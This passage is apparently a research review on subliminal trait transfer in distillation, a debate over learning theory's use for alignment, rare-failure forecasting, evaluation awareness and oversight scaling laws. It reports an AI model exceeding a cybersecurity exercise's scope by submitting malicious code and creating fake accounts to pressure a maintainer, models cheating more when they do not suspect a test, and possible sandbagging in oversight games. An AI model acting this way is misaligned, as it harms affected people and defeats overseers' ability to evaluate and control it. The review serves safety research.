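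The quantitative match is close, but the conditions were favourable. Chen and colleagues kept the teacher's vector small so that the linear approximation would hold, and the student had exactly the parameters needed to copy that vector.

Students trained on sampled numbers instead of probabilities did much worse, even with tens of thousands of sequences. Sampling *N* independent tokens adds noise with variance λ/N to the gradient along each direction. To recover the teacher's vector, training in effect divides the gradient by λ, which leaves noise with variance 1/(λN). With 100,000 tokens, the standard deviation is 0.003 where λ is 1 and 0.1 where λ is 0.001. Long training therefore recovers the weak directions but leaves them noisy. More data reduces this noise, which makes it worthwhile to train for longer.

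### The steering-vector explanation

In most language-model experiments, the teacher has a special prompt but the same weights as the student, so there is no weight change *u* to which the one-step theorem can be applied. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) find in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed vector added to the model's activations. Adding such a vector to a layer is equivalent to changing its bias, so the teacher again resembles a model whose weights have changed slightly.

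They computed one vector for the average shift in activations that the prompt causes in the teacher and another for the shift that fine-tuning causes in the student. The two vectors became steadily more similar during training, but the similarity stayed at about 0.1 for a student trained on ordinary numbers. Removing the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote the numbers prevented nearly all the transfer. Undoing the student's shift along its own vector removed more than half of the trait.

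The account also helps predict which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, how well the teacher's vector steered an untrained model correlated at 0.75 with how strongly the student acquired the preference. Preferences for the four animals whose vectors had no steering effect didn't transfer. Students even learned random vectors, though these didn't produce a recognisable trait.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that students can also acquire learned skills. In a letter-counting task, the best steering vector raised accuracy from 27.3% to 48.8%, while the best student reached 59.8%. This gap counts against the single-vector account but not against the linearized model, in which fine-tuning can move many weights in many directions.

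### Emerald teachers and green students

If the student's first step depends on the gradients it shares with the teacher, related traits should become stronger too. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) tested this on sets of 30 colours, animals or cities. For each teacher trait, it measured how much the student's log-probability rose for every answer in the set. For example, a teacher with a preference for emerald could raise the student's probability of "green" by a larger factor than its probability of "emerald".

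The experiment covered 30 conditions, with several models and data that included numbers, chemical symbols, maths solutions and Python code. Related traits gained more than unrelated ones in every condition. The teacher's own trait gained more than any other answer in about a quarter of the 900 cases, compared with the one in 30 expected by chance. An overseer who tests a student only for its teacher's known trait could therefore miss most of what changed.

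Trait transfer is partly predictable before training. Zhao and Zhong took the shift in activations that each teacher's prompt caused, added it to the untrained student's activations, and recorded which answers became more likely. In twelve settings, these predictions had correlations of 0.35 to 0.81 with the actual transfer. A measure based on associations between particular numbers and traits did much worse, with correlations from −0.13 to 0.44. The first method requires the teacher's prompt, which someone investigating a suspicious dataset may not have.

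During training, the student models first shifted towards a broad group of similar traits and later became more specific. Fixed features would produce this order if the broad shifts lie along high-variance directions, but nobody has checked whether they do.

### Optimizers, adapters and different starting points

The one-step theorem assumes plain gradient descent, but Blank and colleagues found that plain gradient descent didn't transfer traits between language models. It reached about the same training loss as Adam, but the student showed no new preference. They traced this to a small group of LoRA parameters with very large gradients, which dominated the updates. Adam avoids the problem by scaling each parameter's updates separately. They also saw no transfer under full fine-tuning.

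Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, likewise found no transfer under full fine-tuning. With LoRA, transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. Transfer also depended on context. One student, trained with Qwen's default system prompt, mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when that prompt was present and 12.9% when it was absent, compared with 8.9% before training. A fixed kernel could explain the effect of context, since inputs that share an opening tend to have similar gradients, but it doesn't obviously explain why intermediate ranks work best.

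Later experiments overturned the stronger claims. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports transfer under full fine-tuning, and under plain gradient descent after a search for good settings. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) then combined plain gradient descent with full fine-tuning and got transfer in the small model Pythia-160M, using a much higher learning rate than Adam needs. So neither LoRA nor Adam is necessary, but both affect whether the transfer is large enough to notice. This is consistent with the linearized model, because the theorem determines the sign of the student's first step but not its size. Directions that barely affect the numbers also barely affect the training loss, so a student can reach a low loss before it has learned them.

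Tang and colleagues also tested whether the teacher and student need to be the same model. They counted a run as a success if the student's preference for the target animal was stronger than in every control run.

| Pythia teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same random initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
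| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |

Only the first row meets the theorem's condition, because pretraining in a different order leads to different weights at the start of fine-tuning. Shared starting weights greatly strengthen transfer here, but transfer can occur without them. They also don't guarantee strong transfer, since early in pretraining, teachers with a nearly perfect preference passed on little of it to students with identical starting weights.

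The one-step argument doesn't explain transfer between different models. Part of the signal is also simpler than the argument requires, because it lies in how often the teacher uses each number. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the teacher's frequencies, Pythia students still showed 40% to 92% of the same-model transfer. In OLMo, another model family, only 5% to 36% remained. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities could learn the trait more directly, since those probabilities covered animal names even when the text contained none. Leaving the names out of the training loss removed almost all the transfer from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M.

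One could test the linearized model on ordinary fine-tuning by computing the kernel between the number sequences and the question about favourite animals, using it to predict how the student's answer will change, and comparing that prediction with the change after training. Chen and colleagues' experiment comes closest to this test, but training could change only one vector in it.

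## The dispute over what such theory is worth for alignment

Researchers disagree about how much a theory that could predict the results of training would help alignment. The disagreement became public in April 2026, when fourteen theorists published a manifesto for their field. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, responded with a series of sceptical posts, then withdrew part of his criticism.

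### The case for a mechanics of learning

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a theory of neural networks is emerging, which it calls learning mechanics. The theory would describe how training unfolds and predict aggregate quantities such as test error, much as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following any single molecule. It would aim for accurate answers in the typical case instead of rigorous bounds on the worst case. The error formulas for ridge regression already fit this description.

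They offer five kinds of evidence. Theorists can solve some simplified models exactly, including linearized networks. Other models become simpler as their size goes to infinity. Test loss falls as a power law in data, compute and model size. Theorists have worked out how to adjust several training settings as a network grows. Networks with different architectures and data often end up with similar internal representations. The work on training settings has a clear practical use, because a scheme called maximal update parameterization, or μP, lets engineers tune the learning rate on a small network and reuse it on a much wider one.

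Much of this rests on Simon and colleagues' Discretization Hypothesis, that a practical network is a noisy, finite approximation to an infinite one. They admit nobody has proved it or even stated it precisely. A finite-size effect that brought a general benefit available in no other way would refute the hypothesis. They also think explaining scaling laws probably requires limits like the proportional regime. If only the model grows, it can eventually fit the whole dataset, and the limit can't show how error depends on model size.

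The paper acknowledges that forecasts based on linearized networks often overstate how much data a real network needs, and that no theory can reliably predict the exponent of a scaling law in realistic settings.

Simon and colleagues make modest claims about safety. Governments will probably have to regulate AI, and it is hard to regulate something nobody can describe clearly, so a theory that identifies the right variables would help. It could also support mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what a trained network computes. Interpretability researchers often assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, or that each feature matters on only a few inputs, and they could use a theory of training to test such assumptions. But Simon and colleagues concede that the theory would be too low-level to explain by itself what the features mean.

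### How earlier theory lost credibility

Classical learning theory tries to guarantee that test error is close to training error for every model in a class at once. The guarantee gets weaker as the class gets more complex. Lawrence Chan's *the other paper that killed deep learning theory* (2026) describes two results that undermined this approach. In 2016, Zhang and colleagues showed that standard networks can memorise large sets of random labels, so the class they belong to isn't simple enough to give a useful guarantee. Theorists then tried guarantees that depend on properties of the trained network, such as the size of its weights. Nagarajan and Kolter showed in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) that the error bounds from these guarantees can rise as the training set grows, even while test error falls.

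They also built a linear example in which any guarantee of this kind fails. In a version with numbers, each input contains a faint signal that agrees with its label (squared length 0.0005) and random noise spread over 100,000 directions (squared length about 1). A classifier takes one gradient step on 1,000 examples. Its score on an input is the sum of the two contributions below, and it is right when the sum is positive.

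| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 0.5 | 0 ± 0.1 | Right |
| Training example | 0.5 | 1 ± 0.1 | Right |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 0.5 | −1 ± 0.1 | Wrong |

Because the noise is symmetric, the reversed examples are as typical a sample as the originals. A guarantee that holds for every classifier on every typical sample must therefore allow for this classifier getting everything wrong. That makes the guarantee useless, even though the classifier misjudges fewer than one new input in a million.

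Average-case theory gets this example right because reversed training examples almost never appear among new inputs. The last row should still concern an overseer, because a nearly perfect classifier fails on every reversed training example, and someone who knew the training data could construct these inputs deliberately.

### Chan's doubts and partial retraction

Learning mechanics avoids the older theory's failure by giving up worst-case bounds, but Chan thinks its aims are now too modest. Chan thinks there will probably be some theory, but that the case for its being broad or useful is weaker. Most results so far explain facts that experiments had already established. μP is the main exception, and researchers could have found it by experiment or with a simple toy model. Deep learning engineers told Chan that academic theory of this kind hadn't helped them with language models.

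Chan also objects that learning mechanics isn't meant to identify the algorithm a particular network has learned, so even a complete version couldn't be used for rigorous auditing. This objection matters most for alignment, and Simon and colleagues don't really dispute it, since they leave identifying such algorithms to interpretability.

Within days Chan became less pessimistic about infinite-width theory. The pessimism had come largely from judging the theory by the kernel regime, and further reading and conversations drew Chan's attention to mean-field limits, in which networks do learn features.

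The two limits differ in how they scale the network's output. The toy network in the section on kernels divided the sum over its 10,000 pairs of weights by 100, the square root of 10,000, so gradient descent could raise the output by 1 while barely changing the weights, and the kernel grew by only 0.005%. If the network divides by 10,000 instead, gradient descent has to change individual weights by 36% to 55% to raise the output by the same amount, and the kernel grows by 41%. Only with this second scaling do the features still change during training as the width goes to infinity.

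Chan also learned that μP grew out of earlier mean-field work on how signals travel through deep random networks, and wasn't the lone stroke of genius it had seemed. Researchers in that tradition had built on each other's results and made predictions that experiments confirmed. Chan still thinks it is far from established that a theory will explain why large networks generalise or which features they learn, and agrees that μP by itself isn't relevant to safety.

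### The strongest replies

One commenter compared the theory to physics before the Standard Model, arguing that partial theories explain only a tiny fraction of what people observe until enough of them fit together, so their present failures are weak evidence against them. Chan answered that physicists before the Second World War already knew the Sun's composition and how it generates energy, whereas nobody has more than a rudimentary account of how training produces capable models. The analogy shows that patience can be worthwhile in science, but it gives no reason to expect this theory to succeed.

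The same commenter also argued, more technically, that the choice of limit matters a great deal. The kernel regime describes small deviations from a trivial solution, and higher-order corrections fix little of its poor generalisation. Mean-field theory can start from nontrivial solutions. The commenter mentioned unpublished work that uses mean-field theory to explain how a network could learn any rule that fits in a small circuit from a manageable number of examples. Mean-field theory also reproduces the algorithm that networks learn for modular addition, which the kernel regime doesn't. That would be a real advance on the fixed-feature picture, though the small-circuit result so far applies to an idealised Bayesian learner and not to gradient descent. An overseer would also need to know the error of a student trained on weak labels, which is harder to determine than whether a rule is learnable.

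Another commenter thought that if such sophisticated theory is hard to connect to the leading models, a theory of data is probably what's missing. Chan replied that generalisation also depends on the learner. The commenter has a point in the case of weak supervision, because a theory of training alone can't determine how a teacher's mistakes line up with the student's features.

### Average errors and rare acts

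Even if learning mechanics met all its goals, it would mainly predict averages, while an overseer worries most about rare acts that do severe damage. A low average error limits how common large errors can be. If the average squared error is 0.02, at most 2% of inputs can have a squared error of 1 or more. But that still allows up to 20,000 such errors in a million inputs, and the average doesn't show how much damage each one does.

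An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026 shows why this limitation matters. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of a cybersecurity exercise in 9 of 43 runs. In the most severe case, as AISI (2026) describes it, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, though no real-world harm resulted. A perfect forecast of how often the model would solve the exercise would not have predicted any of this behavior.

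A theorist could try to calculate the probability of a severe act directly, since a probability is also an average. But it depends on the tail of a distribution, where the Gaussian replacement is least reliable. Suppose a model misbehaves when some internal score falls below a threshold. The table compares a Gaussian score with one that has slightly heavier tails, so that its standardised fourth power averages 4 instead of 3. (It follows a Student t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom.)

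| Threshold, in standard deviations below the mean | Gaussian forecast | Heavier-tailed score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 14.5% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.06% |

The forecast is nearly right for common errors but about 19 times too low for rare ones.

Testing the model directly avoids that problem but takes many runs. To be 95% confident that an act occurs in fewer than one run in 100,000, an overseer has to observe about 300,000 runs without it, and those runs must resemble real use.

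### Models that suspect a test

That resemblance is hard to achieve because leading models increasingly suspect when they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

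This breaks the assumption that test inputs and real inputs come from the same distribution. In the regression picture, suppose the model has one extra feature, equal to 1 in a test and 0 in real use. The feature is the same in every test, so no number of tests can reveal how much weight the model gives it. The tests measure the model's ordinary behaviour plus the effect of being tested, but the overseer needs to know the ordinary behaviour alone.

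Models sometimes behave differently when they suspect a test. The clearest sign of this is in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, where peralice (2026) added one line to a prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one obviously artificial task, so peralice calls the results very tentative.

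Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite gap, with all six models they studied doing worse in OpenAI's safety evaluations than in comparable decisions in production. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose shifted its results substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was wrong. An overseer therefore can't correct for test awareness by assuming that every model behaves better when it knows it is being tested.

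It is unclear how much awareness of being tested changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. Anthropic's automated audits found that this awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, but cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed.

A forecast goes wrong only if suspicion changes behaviour and is more common in tests than in real use. As a hypothetical example, a model might cheat 7% of the time when it suspects a test and 34% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 96% of evaluations but only 10% of real tasks, it would cheat in about 8% of evaluations and 31% of real tasks. If it were equally suspicious in both settings, the test result would be accurate. Measuring the gap therefore requires production data, which Hsu and Arnesen have but most outside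 evaluators don't.

### Forecasting oversight from games

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, forecast how well oversight will work without using any theory of training. They treat oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger model that tries to get past the overseer. The four games they study are a debate, a search for backdoors in code, the hidden-role game Mafia, and a set of war games. For each side of each game, they fit a curve that relates a model's skill to its general capability. The curve is flat for models too weak to play, rises in a straight line, and then flattens again.

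Both quantities use the Elo scale from chess, on which a player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about one game in 11. Engels and colleagues also study chains, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next. Shorter steps make each check easier, but every extra check is another chance to fail. For example, if the rules of a game give the overseer a 400-point advantage, it has a 50% chance against a model rated 400 points higher. Splitting that gap into two equal steps gives a 58% chance that every check succeeds, but splitting it into four gives only 52%.

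"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimates that when a system is 400 Elo points ahead of its overseer in general capability, oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the backdoor task and 9.4% in the war games. The rates fall further for stronger systems.

These are probabilities of success, whereas Xue and colleagues' measure, the most widely tested forecast from the fixed-feature theory, can only rank teachers. The games also include an opponent trying to win, so they cover deliberate attempts to evade oversight, which can go undetected in an average over ordinary tasks.

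The forecasts also rest on demanding assumptions. A single capability score has to predict skill in every role, the fitted curves have to hold for models stronger than any in the experiments, and success in a party game or a debate has to be informative about real oversight. The models also have to play as well as they can. If a strong model recognised the game as a test and held back, the overseer would seem more likely to succeed than it is, and extending the curve would carry that error into the forecasts for stronger models.
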